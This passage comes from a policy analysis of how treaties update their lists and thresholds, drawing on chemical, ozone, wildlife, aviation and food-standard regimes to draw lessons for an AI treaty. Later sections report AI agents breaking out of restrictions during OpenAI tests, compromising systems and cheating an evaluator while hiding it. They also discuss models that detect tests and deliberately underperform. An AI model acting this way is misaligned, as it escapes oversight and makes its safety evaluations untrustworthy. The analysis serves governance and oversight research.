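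Russia's objection delayed the first proposal by roughly eight months. It also gave Russia something to bargain with, and Kimball reports that Russia changed its position once other states had accepted Russia's own additions. Two thirds of the conference could still have outvoted Russia. A similar rule seems a reasonable compromise for an AI treaty, because a single power could force a debate on a new test method but could not prevent its adoption. However, the whole process took almost 20 months. If training efficiency tripled each year, a model that initially required the threshold amount of compute could be trained with about a sixth of that amount by the end of the process.

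### The Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention started with 12 pollutants. A committee of experts recommends additions, and the conference of the parties decides. Most parties are bound by a new listing unless they opt out within a year. But on joining, a state could declare that listings would bind it only if it ratified them, and 18 of the 186 parties have kept such a declaration. They include China, India, Russia, Canada and Australia. (The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.)

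The conference made 23 decisions to list chemicals between 2009 and 2023. The official United Nations record, *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, shows how many of these decisions some of the larger opt-in parties had accepted by May 2026.

| Party | Listing decisions accepted, out of 23 | Most recent acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0 | None |
| India | 8 | December 2020 |
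| Russia | 10 | August 2020 |
| Canada | 15 | May 2022 |
| China | 17 | March 2023 |
| South Korea | 20 | November 2024 |

The number of chemicals is slightly lower, because two of the decisions list the same one, hexachlorobutadiene. India has accepted 7 chemicals and China 16. China had accepted 11 decisions before 8 March 2023, when it ratified six more at once. Three of those six dated from 2015, so China took more than seven years to accept them. The opt-in rule does not have to be this slow, since South Korea has accepted every listing up to 2022. But none of the 18 had accepted any of the three chemicals added in 2023.

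Australia's zero is partly due to its approval procedure. The Australian Department of Agriculture explains in *Stockholm Convention* that each chemical needs separate approval after the conference lists it. Australia can still control a chemical under its own law. In July 2025 it banned the import, export and manufacture of PFOS, PFOA and PFHxS, three "forever chemicals" on the Stockholm list, according to the NSW Environment Protection Authority's *Three PFAS Chemicals Banned This Week* (2025). Other parties have no treaty right to hold Australia to that ban.

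Parties under the opt-out rule behave very differently. New Zealand, Serbia, the EU and Japan all opted out of listings that the conference adopted between 2009 and 2019, and all later withdrew their objections. In a typical case, the EU opted out of the listing of HBCDD, a flame retardant, two days before the November 2014 deadline because its own legislation was not ready, then accepted the listing in April 2016. So these governments used the opt-out mainly to gain time. An opt-in party can get the same delay, or a permanent exemption, without giving a reason.

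More parties have opted out recently. Six parties (Ethiopia, the EU, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the United Kingdom) refused to accept the 2023 listing of UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight. The last two notices arrived on 25 February 2025, the day before the listing took effect, according to the Stockholm Convention's own list. Ethiopia then asked the conference to add an exemption for sealing tape and adhesives used in aircraft, and the conference agreed. This was the first time it had reopened a listing to add an exemption, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), and many delegations insisted that it should not become a precedent.

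At the same meeting, in spring 2025, the conference listed the pesticide chlorpyrifos and two groups of industrial chemicals. To reach agreement, it allowed many exemptions. COLEAD's *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention* reports 22 for chlorpyrifos, although the expert committee had recommended seven. Some exemptions for one of the industrial groups, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, cover military equipment and can last until 2041. Some delegations complained that governments were requesting exemptions at the conference to avoid scientific review, while others cited food security and the lack of proven alternatives.

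The date on which these listings take effect is unclear. COLEAD gives 9 October 2026, a year after a first official notice to the parties. But the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), a second notice dated 16 December 2025, also gives the parties a year from communication to object. Counted from that notice, the period ends on 16 December 2026. Two months of doubt would be too long for an AI treaty with short deadlines, so its drafters would need to specify which notice starts the objection period.

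The Stockholm record is also better evidence of how China might approach an AI treaty than China's membership of large treaties with majority procedures. Under Stockholm, China could choose to be bound by new listings unless it objected, or only by those it ratified, and it chose ratification. If an AI treaty offered the same choice, China, India and Russia would probably choose ratification again, and the states most able to train frontier models might be the last to accept a new control.

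### CITES and the ivory ban

CITES bans commercial trade in species listed in its Appendix I and requires permits for those in Appendix II. In October 1989 the parties voted 76 to 11 to move the African elephant to Appendix I, which ended the legal ivory trade between most countries. The change took effect 90 days after the meeting, on 18 January 1990.

Parties could enter a reservation during those 90 days. Several southern African states did so, including Botswana, South Africa and Zimbabwe, because their herds were healthy and ivory paid for conservation. Britain entered a six-month reservation for Hong Kong, where traders held large stocks. These reservations had limited value because a party with a reservation counts as a non-party for trade in that species, and the other parties still may not buy from it. Japan, the largest ivory market, accepted the ban, so the exporters lost their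 main customer even though they had kept the right to sell. They got some relief only in 1997, when the parties moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Appendix II and allowed a limited sale to Japan.

A list of AI chips could work in a similar way if it controlled exports. A state would gain little by refusing to restrict a new type of chip if all the states that made the chip or wanted to buy it had accepted the restriction. A list of prohibited training methods would not have this advantage, because a state can train a model without a trading partner.

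### The cannabis vote of 2020

Under the 1961 drug convention, parties have no right to opt out of a change to the schedules, and most of them have no vote on it either. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs decides, acting on advice from the WHO. Its 53 members are elected, while the convention has more than 180 parties. A party that dislikes a decision can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review it, but must comply in the meantime. (The 1971 convention on psychotropic substances requires two thirds of the commission's members and lets a party decline some of the controls on a newly listed substance.)

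On 2 December 2020 the commission voted by 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from Schedule IV, which is for drugs considered especially harmful and of little medical value. If one supporter had voted the other way, the tie would have defeated the proposal. The governments that voted against it had to accept the result, but it changed little for them. Cannabis remained in Schedule I, which still limits it to medical and scientific use, and the convention allows any party to keep stricter controls than the treaty requires.

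Many new substances have been added to the drug schedules without much resistance, probably because most governments already wanted to ban them. A vote to tighten controls on a valuable product would be a harder test of the procedure. A small elected commission could update an AI treaty's lists faster than a conference of all the parties. But the United States and China would be unlikely to accept one without permanent seats, and even with them, each would worry about losing a close vote, such as 27 to 25.

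### Asbestos and the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention requires less of its parties than any of the other four treaties. Listing a chemical helps governments learn about its dangers before they decide whether to accept it, but does not ban it. Yet a few states have blocked more new entries to this list than to any of the others, because adding one requires consensus.

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the best-known case. The conference agreed in 2006 that it met all the criteria for listing. *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* reports that six parties still opposed listing it at the 2025 meeting, and the conference deferred the decision to its next meeting. The conference has also deferred several pesticides, including chlorpyrifos, a few days after the Stockholm conference had agreed to eliminate it. IISD's *BRS COPs Protect Health and Environment by Making Visible the Invisible*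 quotes an analysis that called this result "especially galling" for some delegates, because governments had agreed to end the chemical's use but not to share information when they traded it.

Although the treaty's duties are modest, several developing countries opposed listings, arguing that private certification schemes treat the Rotterdam list as a blacklist and that farmers can lose export markets as a result. Observers replied that the major schemes already classed the chemicals in question as hazardous. The dispute suggests that a listing can be hard to agree on even when its legal effects are weak, because states care how others will use the list.

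In 2023 some parties tried to get round the consensus rule by proposing a new annex for chemicals that had met the criteria but failed to win consensus. The import procedure would have applied to these chemicals only among countries that ratified the annex. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters vote it needed. Two years later Kazakhstan proposed dropping a chemical from the agenda after three unsuccessful meetings, but withdrew the idea. The parties also could not agree on a permanent committee to examine the treaty's effectiveness, and settled for training, translation and collecting more information. The consensus rule is unchanged.

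When consensus exists, the procedure is quick. The Rotterdam Convention's conference listed the pesticide carbosulfan on 6 May 2025, and the listing became binding on all parties on 22 October, less than six months later. But a consensus rule is very hard to remove once a treaty is in force, because the states that benefit from it can resist the change. The negotiators of an AI treaty would therefore have to include a fallback vote from the start.

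### Annexes with political weight

Governments sometimes put their most important decisions in an annex. The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investors in energy and lets them take governments to arbitration. One of its annexes lists products excluded from this protection, and for decades it contained little more than firewood, charcoal and coal tar oils. In December 2024, the Energy Charter Conference's *Modifications and Changes to Annexes to the Energy Charter Treaty* used the same annex to withdraw protection from most fossil fuel investments in the EU and the United Kingdom.

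The exclusion applied to new investments from 3 September 2025. Existing investments in the EU would keep their protection for another ten years after the change entered into force, but not beyond 2040. In the United Kingdom, existing coal investments would lose protection when the change entered into force, and existing oil and gas investments would lose it ten years later. There are exceptions for some gas power plants and for pipelines that can carry hydrogen. The parties called the arrangement "an exceptional measure" and said it should not serve as a basis for other agreements.

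The annex allowed different rules for each region without rewriting the treaty for everyone. But the change came too late to keep its main beneficiaries, the EU and the United Kingdom, in the treaty. Both had already given notice that they were leaving, and both had left by the middle of 2025. An AI treaty might use a similar annex to set separate chip limits for each major power.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, used an annex to postpone settling a dispute. Countries that share samples and genetic data from dangerous viruses want a guaranteed share of the vaccines that companies develop from them. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it free, but the detailed terms are left to an annex. The Assembly asked a working group to draft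 the annex for its May 2026 session, and decided not to open the agreement for signature until it had adopted the annex.

That condition protected the developing countries, since nobody could adopt the rest of the agreement without the annex. It also meant that the hardest question could delay the rest. Negotiators who could not agree on a compute cap would face the same choice. They could let the treaty take effect without a cap, and perhaps never get one, or delay the reporting and inspection rules until they agreed on a number.

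### Closed lists and general definitions

A closed list controls only the items on it, which makes the law clear and lets a customs officer check a shipment against it. But manufacturers can switch to a close relative of a banned item, which remains permitted until the parties add it. The Stockholm Convention listed PFOS in 2009, PFOA in 2019, PFHxS in 2022 and another group of related chemicals in 2025. Delegates in 2025 were still discussing how to stop industry from replacing one such chemical with another. Listing whole families of chemicals helps, as the Stockholm and chemical weapons lists both do, but someone has to foresee which relatives matter.

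The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose rather than by list. Any toxic chemical counts, along with the ingredients for making it, unless it is intended for a permitted use such as medicine or industry and the type and quantity fit that use. The schedules, which OPCW notes are not a definition of chemical weapons, only determine which chemicals parties must declare and inspectors must check. The Salisbury poison was therefore already illegal as a weapon in 2018, two years before it was listed, and the delay affected only routine verification.

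This combination would suit an AI treaty. A general rule could prohibit training any model with certain dangerous capabilities, by whatever method, while an annex listed the compute thresholds and types of chip that trigger reporting and inspection. If the annex fell behind, a developer who found a training method that needed less compute would avoid inspection for a while, but the model would still be prohibited. Parties could also update the annex with less at stake, because lowering a reporting threshold would not by itself ban anything.

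But the general rule would be harder to apply than the one for chemicals. A few kilograms of nerve agent have no plausible civilian use, whereas the same AI model can design medicines and help an attacker. A definition based on purpose would therefore cover very little. One based on capability would require predicting what a model will be able to do, which nobody can do reliably. Scher and colleagues chose a compute limit for that reason.

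Somebody must also decide whether a particular case falls under the definition. This is often a matter of measurement with a closed list, but with a general definition it can mean accusing a government. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention disagreed so strongly over whether the OPCW should identify those responsible for attacks that they had to settle the question by a vote in June 2018. The CWC Coalition reports that the dispute was still disrupting budget decisions at later meetings. An AI treaty with a general prohibition would need a similar power to investigate from the start, or the parties would probably treat the thresholds in its annex as the real limit.

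## Who tells the parties that the rules are out of date?

Somebody has to notice that a list or limit is out of date before any of these procedures can start, and a government that benefits from an outdated limit has no reason to point it out. Many treaties give this job to a body of experts. To have any effect, the experts need a mandate to examine the limits themselves, access to the relevant evidence, and a timetable that governments cannot quietly delay. The parties also need some duty to respond, or they can ignore the advice.

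### Fixed dates in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol comes closest to meeting all these conditions. UNEP's *Article 6* schedules the assessments that inform the protocol's adjustments. These assessments began in 1990 and take place at least every four years. At least a year before each assessment, the parties convene panels of experts and decide what they should study. The panels report within a year of being convened. The three current panels cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics.

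Under article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties must also base any decision to add a chemical on these assessments. The article provides only that they "may" make such changes, so they must look at the evidence but can leave every limit as it is.

UNEP began the Montreal Protocol's assessment process in 1988, before the treaty was in force, with four panels, according to *Assessment Panels*, an account of the panels' history. UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989) describes how a working group of governments then met in Nairobi from 28 August to 5 September 1989 to combine the four reports and recommend changes to the treaty. Terms of reference published by UNEP required the secretariat to send the combined report to every party at least eight months before the 1990 meeting in London. Scientists wrote the findings and government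 delegates wrote the recommendations, which kept most of the bargaining out of the science.

The London adjustments entered into force 18 months after the Nairobi session.

The London Amendment, which UNEP reproduces, also required the parties to review in 1992 whether they could phase out methyl chloroform, a solvent, faster than planned, and to review the timetable for developing countries by 1995. In 1992 the first review led the parties to move the end of methyl chloroform use in developed countries from 2005 to 1996, and in 1995 the second led them to settle new dates for developing countries. They might have acted anyway, but because the reviews were already scheduled, nobody had to work to get these subjects onto the agenda.

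The parties could also act quickly on advice without a special deadline. In 2006 the technology panel reported that good substitutes existed for most uses of HCFCs, and the parties agreed to the faster phase-out a year later. They adopted no further adjustments until 2018, although the panels reported in 2010 and 2014. This gap is weak evidence that they ignored the advice, because the HCFC dates already ran to 2030 and new limits on HFCs needed an amendment.

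According to UNEP, the panels carry out tasks that the parties request between the four-year assessments. The technology panel's work on methyl bromide was the most contentious, because it advised on how much of the pesticide each country's farmers really needed. The panel relies heavily on people from industry, who know whether a substitute works in a factory or a field but may also have a stake in the answer. In 2012 the parties responded to concerns about these conflicts of interest by adopting a code of conduct and disclosure rules. Excluding people from industry would have deprived the panel of much of its expertise.

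### Three stages before a Stockholm listing

The Stockholm Convention's review committee has 31 members, all experts whom governments put forward and the conference of the parties appoints. It starts work when a party proposes a chemical, and article 8 of the convention takes the proposal through three stages:

1. The committee screens the chemical against fixed criteria. It must persist in the environment, build up in living things, travel long distances and show signs of causing harm.
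2. The committee prepares a risk profile and decides whether the chemical is likely to do enough harm far from its source to warrant global action. A lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to stop.
3. The committee evaluates possible controls, including their costs and the alternatives, and recommends whether the conference should list the chemical.

The conference must then decide, taking "due account" of the recommendation. This duty is stronger than the ozone treaty's because it requires a decision on a specific proposal. Through 2025 the conference had listed every chemical the committee recommended, though often with more exemptions, as with chlorpyrifos.

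The committee usually meets once a year and takes at least one meeting for each stage, while the conference meets every two years. Chlorpyrifos took about four years from proposal to listing, and UV-328 took about three. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, took eleven years, from 2006 to 2017. If training efficiency tripled every year, a compute threshold would drift by a factor of 243 in five years, so an AI treaty could use the same order of stages but would need a faster schedule.

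Governments choose the experts, so national interests also influence the committee. India was a major producer of the pesticide endosulfan, and its committee member opposed the case against the chemical. The committee can decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and it voted to advance the proposal. The conference listed endosulfan in 2011, but new listings bind India only if it ratifies them, and it has not ratified this one.

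The Rotterdam Convention has a similar expert committee, but it requires consensus to list a chemical, so a few states have been able to keep white asbestos off the list without refuting the committee's findings. Since many of the same governments attend both conferences, the quality of the advice is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Advice on chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts. The OPCW's Director-General appoints them from people nominated by the parties, and they serve in a personal capacity. The board advises the Director-General, who passes its work on to governments. Its reports inform the treaty's review conferences, but its findings do not oblige the parties to debate or vote on a change.

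The board's record on Novichok nerve agents shows why access to evidence matters. A former Soviet scientist had described them publicly, yet in 2013 the board reported that it had too little information to comment on their existence or properties. After the Salisbury poisoning in March 2018, the Director-General asked for advice on new types of nerve agent, and the board replied that July, three months before the first proposal to update the list. The board worked quickly once asked, but the request came only after an attack, and the states that knew most about the chemicals had kept their knowledge secret.

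The parties have sometimes taken up a long-running scientific question without being prompted by a crisis. In December 2021 they decided by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, that the treaty does not allow police to spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The board had examined such chemicals for years.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was set up without any scientific body. Its review conferences are supposed to consider new scientific developments, but they normally take place only about every five years. In December 2022 the parties created a working group to develop, among other things, a permanent way of reviewing science and technology. Most delegations supported the idea but disagreed about whether every party should have a seat or a smaller group of experts should do the work. Negotiators also linked the question to harder ones about verification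 and assistance. The group works by consensus, and in December 2024 it again failed to agree.

Adding a scientific body to a treaty already in force gives every party something to bargain with. Negotiators of an AI treaty would do better to create the scientific body in the original text, when states that want the treaty's limits can insist on it.

### The UN's panel on AI

The United Nations already has a scientific panel on AI, though it serves no treaty. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out its mandate. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members can have the same nationality or affiliation. They summarise existing research in one annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can issue shorter briefs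 when they think it necessary.

The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of up to two days. Governments discuss the report and the meeting's co-chairs write a summary, but no government has to reply. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI. That would be a serious gap in a treaty between rivals, because a military laboratory could train the models the treaty was meant to limit.

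The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025, but countries disputed the appointment of its members six months later. The United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained, objecting that the Russian nominee had close links with state institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The Inquirer reports that the members came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies, but that the Trump administration complained of "the nontransparent way" they were chosen.

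Tony Oweke, who has represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute over the panel's independence in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel, which richer countries fiercely opposed. Almost everyone wanted to protect it from big technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. The resolution also did not say how the panel should set its rules of procedure.

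Oweke contrasts the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. Government approval makes it harder for states to disown the findings, but an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years.

The AI panel has been far quicker. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members' terms began, and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. On 21 September it also published a brief about AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) that broke out of their restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI between May and July. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

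According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's findings need no UN approval. This partly explains how the panel could publish an assessment within about two months of the incident. The faster process also involves less checking. The panel issued the brief as an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

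Outside experts disagreed with the panel's diagnosis. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the brief mistakes a failure of security and corporate oversight for a fault in the model, and reads too much intention into the text that agents produce. They would put more weight on the developer's legal liability. The panel's press release did describe neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson of the incident, but the panel was more concerned that current training methods tend to produce agents with goals of their own.

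Under a treaty, this disagreement would affect which rule the parties changed. If the main problem was weak security, they would tighten the duties on developers. If it was how developers train agents, they might need new capability tests or a lower compute cap. An advisory body whose expertise was too narrow could lead them to amend the wrong annex.

### Other AI bodies

The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, is the closest thing to a rival to the UN panel's assessment. But Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also leads this report, and the panel's preliminary report cites the 2026 edition repeatedly. The two are therefore a less independent check on each other than their separate mandates suggest. The safety report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Its writers issued two interim updates in late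 2025 because an annual report was too slow.

Several governments also run AI safety or security institutes, whose staff test models directly. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of these institutes to compare methods and run joint tests. The founding members included the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. The institutes can advise their own governments and agree on good testing practice, but their access to unreleased models has depended largely on voluntary agreements with developers.

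| Body | What starts its work | What it may recommend | What governments must do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone assessment panels | A date at least every four years, or a request from the parties | Technical findings and options | Assess the limits; change is optional |
| Stockholm review committee | A party's proposal | Listing a chemical, with any exemptions | Decide whether to list it |
| Chemical weapons advisory board | Mainly requests from the Director-General, and review conferences | Technical advice | Nothing |
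| UN panel on AI | An annual deadline; its own choice for briefs | Nothing prescriptive | Nothing, though the panel presents its report to them |
| *International AI Safety Report* | A regular publication cycle | No policies | Nothing |
| Network of AI institutes | Its members' agreement | Shared testing methods | Nothing |

None of these bodies can change a binding rule. The ozone and Stockholm experts have influence because a conference that can change the rules has to consider their work. The three AI bodies have no such conference to report to and would need a treaty to gain comparable influence.

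### Evidence that companies hold

Ozone scientists can measure the air without a manufacturer's permission. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the Montreal Protocol had banned worldwide since 2010, were rising again. Further measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, though no government had declared the production. An advisory body on AI has no comparable way to measure a model that a company has trained but not released.

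In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and design most of the safety tests for their own systems. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Leading developers have also begun to restrict models that exceed their internal risk thresholds, so outsiders have the least access to the models that would matter most for a treaty.

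The September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, depended on the same sources. By its own account, it drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and wider research. Hugging Face was a victim and had its own records. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the panel might have had only OpenAI's account.

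A treaty could give its advisory body a right to obtain training records, incident reports and access to models for testing. Developers would object that this exposes trade secrets, and governments would worry about rivals learning how to build the same model. The ozone panels never had to solve that problem at this scale. As a compromise, a few cleared staff could examine the models and send the parties only their conclusions. But a government would then have to accept a lower cap based on evidence it could not check.

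### Models that recognise tests

Even full access may not be enough. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that models may detect when they are being tested and could underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model might do this on its own or on a person's instructions, and either would make an outdated limit look adequate. In the OpenAI incident, agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

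The panel discusses several partial remedies. Examiners can read a model's written reasoning, but this helps only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. They can also train a separate program to predict from a model's internal activity whether it is being honest, which requires much deeper access than asking it questions. Tracking models after release would catch some behaviour that tests miss, but it comes too late for a treaty that aims to stop dangerous models from being built. Openly downloadable models are also harder to track.

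A reassuring test result should count for less than an alarming one. A model that demonstrates a dangerous capability certainly has it, but when a model fails to demonstrate one, the test may be poor or the model may be holding back. A treaty could therefore let one well-documented alarming result start a review, while requiring several kinds of evidence before the parties loosen a limit.

### Triggers and duties to respond

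The simplest trigger for a review is a fixed date. An AI treaty could add a trigger based on measured change, such as a review whenever the computation needed for a given capability has halved since the last revision. The parties would then not have to predict the pace of progress. If the computation needed fell by a factor of 1.6 each year, a review would come about every 18 months. At a factor of 3, it would come every seven or eight months, and at a factor of 10, every three or four.

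But estimates of this gain differ enormously, and a government that wanted to keep an old limit would dispute the measurement. The parties would have to agree on the models, tests and statistical method beforehand, and accept that the tests will need replacing. Serious incidents could be a third trigger, since they are harder to dispute. The MIRI draft does not make its model tests a trigger of this kind, but under *Article XIII* the results inform decisions about whether to revise thresholds.

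Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" when the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate, but it does not have to.

A treaty could go further and require the parties to vote on the experts' recommendation within, say, 90 days, and to publish their reasons if they rejected it. Each state would keep any veto it had, but it could no longer block a change by delaying the vote, and it would have to explain a refusal in public. A stronger rule would let the recommendation take effect unless the parties voted it down. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has a similar rule for its Executive Council's recommendations on changes to its list of chemicals, but that council is made up of governments, not independent experts.

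States would probably not give the same power to independent scientists. Governments will fight harder over who sits on the panel if its recommendations carry more weight, and the UN vote was already bitter over a panel that cannot make recommendations. The duty to hold a vote looks more achievable for a compute cap, because the parties would still decide the outcome and the experts would control only when the vote took place. For test methods and conversion rates, where less is at stake, states might accept the stronger rule.

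## Can technical organisations write the detailed rules?

Even if experts can force a vote, the parties still have to hold one for every new test or unit of measurement. A treaty can avoid this by setting a duty and leaving the details to another organisation's standard. For example, it might require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities "in accordance with" a named standard, and let the engineers who write that standard choose the tests.

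### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference points to the standard as it stood on a certain date. A parliament can read exactly what it is approving, but the text ages like any other annex, and the parties have to change the treaty to adopt a newer edition. A moving reference points to whichever edition is current. It keeps up without any action by the parties, but it commits them to rules that nobody has written yet, from an organisation in which they may have no vote. (Some constitutions also limit how far a government can hand over rule-making in this way.)

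Suppose a treaty bans any model that passes 60 of the 100 tasks in a standard test, and the standards body later lowers the limit to 40. If the treaty refers to a fixed version of the standard, the limit stays at 60 until the parties change it. If it refers to the latest version, a model that passes 50 tasks becomes illegal immediately, although no government has agreed to ban it.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea already uses a moving reference. It requires states to hold their ships to pollution rules at least as strict as "generally accepted" international ones. IMO writes most of those rules, so they can apply to a state that never joined the IMO treaty containing them. Other treaties soften a moving reference by letting states object to a new standard or explain why they will not follow it.

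### Aviation standards and differences

The Chicago Convention of 1944 is the main treaty on civil aviation. Its 19 annexes cover matters from pilots' licences to accident investigation, and the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, can change them without a conference of the parties. Two thirds of the council's 36 member states must vote for a change. It then takes effect after three months, or later if the council chooses, unless a majority of the convention's 193 parties (at least 97 states) disapprove. By comparison, 36 objections can stop an amendment to the shipping rules on air pollution. No majority has ever disapproved an ICAO standard.

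A state that cannot or will not follow a standard has an easier option under article 38. It notifies ICAO of how its own rules differ from the standard, and ICAO tells the other states. When the council amends a standard, the state must give this notice within 60 days of adoption. *Implementation of Annex 9*, a presentation by an ICAO official (Thaker, 2018), describes the standards as having "a conditional binding force".

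If a state's requirements for pilot licences or airworthiness certificates fall below ICAO's minimum standards, other states need not recognise those documents, and its airlines may be unable to fly abroad. Over the high seas, where no state makes the law, ICAO's rules of the air apply without exception.

Differences also give pilots information about the airspace they are entering. HungaroControl (2023), which runs Hungary's air traffic services, publishes a list that sorts the country's differences into ICAO's three categories. Category A is for national rules stricter than the standard, B is for rules that differ in kind, and C is for rules that are weaker or missing.

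Many states don't keep such careful records. ICAO's safety auditors have repeatedly found states with no working procedure for identifying and reporting their differences. According to a paper for ICAO's 2013 assembly, the reporting system was also a problem, because ICAO still told states to use a paper form that an online system was supposed to have replaced, and the online system needed to be easier to use. A state that has filed nothing may comply fully or may never have checked. An AI treaty could remove this ambiguity by treating silence as a declaration of full compliance, which inspectors could then test.

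The right to file a difference would suit test methods and reporting formats, because the other parties would at least know how a state's results differed from theirs. But it would make a compute cap optional.

The council's membership would be another difficulty. The Chicago Convention reserves some seats for the states that matter most in air transport, but the ICAO assembly decides who gets them, and Russia lost its seat in 2022. The United States and China would probably insist on permanent seats, as with the commission that schedules drugs. The procedure is also slower than its three-month minimum suggests, since a standard usually takes around two years to get from proposal to adoption.

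### How a food standard acquired legal force

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food agency and the WHO set up in 1963, writes food standards that no country has to adopt. These standards gained legal weight in 1995 through the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. Under the agreement, a national rule is presumed lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard. A country that sets a stricter rule needs a scientific justification, and other governments can challenge the rule at the WTO. The agreement refers to Codex standards without specifying a date, so each new standard can change the legal position of every WTO member.

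An early test came in 1995, when Codex approved residue limits for several growth hormones used in cattle by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions, although the EU banned beef from animals treated with them. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges held that Codex standards were not binding in themselves, but still ruled against the ban because the EU had no adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and in 1999 the United States put 100% tariffs on European goods worth $116.8 million a year.

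Governments therefore knew what was at stake when Codex considered ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Meat exporters wanted the commission to set a limit for residues in meat. It failed to agree on one in 2011, and the USTR, the US government's trade office, complained that politics was overriding the science. In July 2012 the commission adopted limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to the WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

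With 136 votes cast, 69 is the smallest possible majority. Global Farmer Network's *Ractopamine maximum residue standards approved by Codex* puts the commission's membership at about 185 countries plus the EU, so roughly 40 members took no part. The vote was only the third in Codex's 49 years, according to the American Feed Industry Association in All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012).

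Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* calls the decision a big win for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada, because it made strict national rules easier to challenge. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reported that the EU's agriculture ministers deplored the adoption of an international standard by simple majority. The EU kept its ban on ractopamine.

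Supporters described the vote as a victory for science, and an independent expert committee had found the limits safe. But the EU's food safety agency had judged in 2009 that the human volunteer study behind the proposed safe dose was too weak to rely on. The two sides disagreed about the evidence and about how much evidence a government needs before it allows a drug in food. A standards body can help with the evidence, but it has no special authority on how much risk is acceptable.

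An AI treaty would also have to avoid a side effect of the food rules, which expose a country to legal challenge if its standards are stricter than Codex but do not stop it from being more lenient. Another WTO agreement, on technical regulations, requires governments to base product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. A weak international standard for AI testing could therefore be used to challenge any government that demanded more. To prevent this, the treaty should say that its standards are a minimum.

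### AI standards and Europe's missed deadlines

Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, write standards through committees of national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI dates from 2017. An American organisation runs its secretariat and its first chairman worked for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, so rivals can evidently cooperate on this kind of work. The committee has produced standards on vocabulary, risk management and impact assessment. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. These standards mostly cover good management, and a company could follow ISO/IEC 42001 fully while training a model of any size.

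The EU's AI Act sets general duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, and the EU tried to get more specific standards to go with them. If a developer follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission requested, the law presumes that the developer has met the corresponding duties. The Commission told the EU's ombudsman that this presumption applies only once it has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

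The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not cover one of these duties, running a quality management system, because it found "foundational differences" between the standard's concept of risk and the Act's. ISO's management standards address anything that could affect an organisation's objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people. Anyone borrowing an existing standard for an AI treaty would have to check for the same problem.

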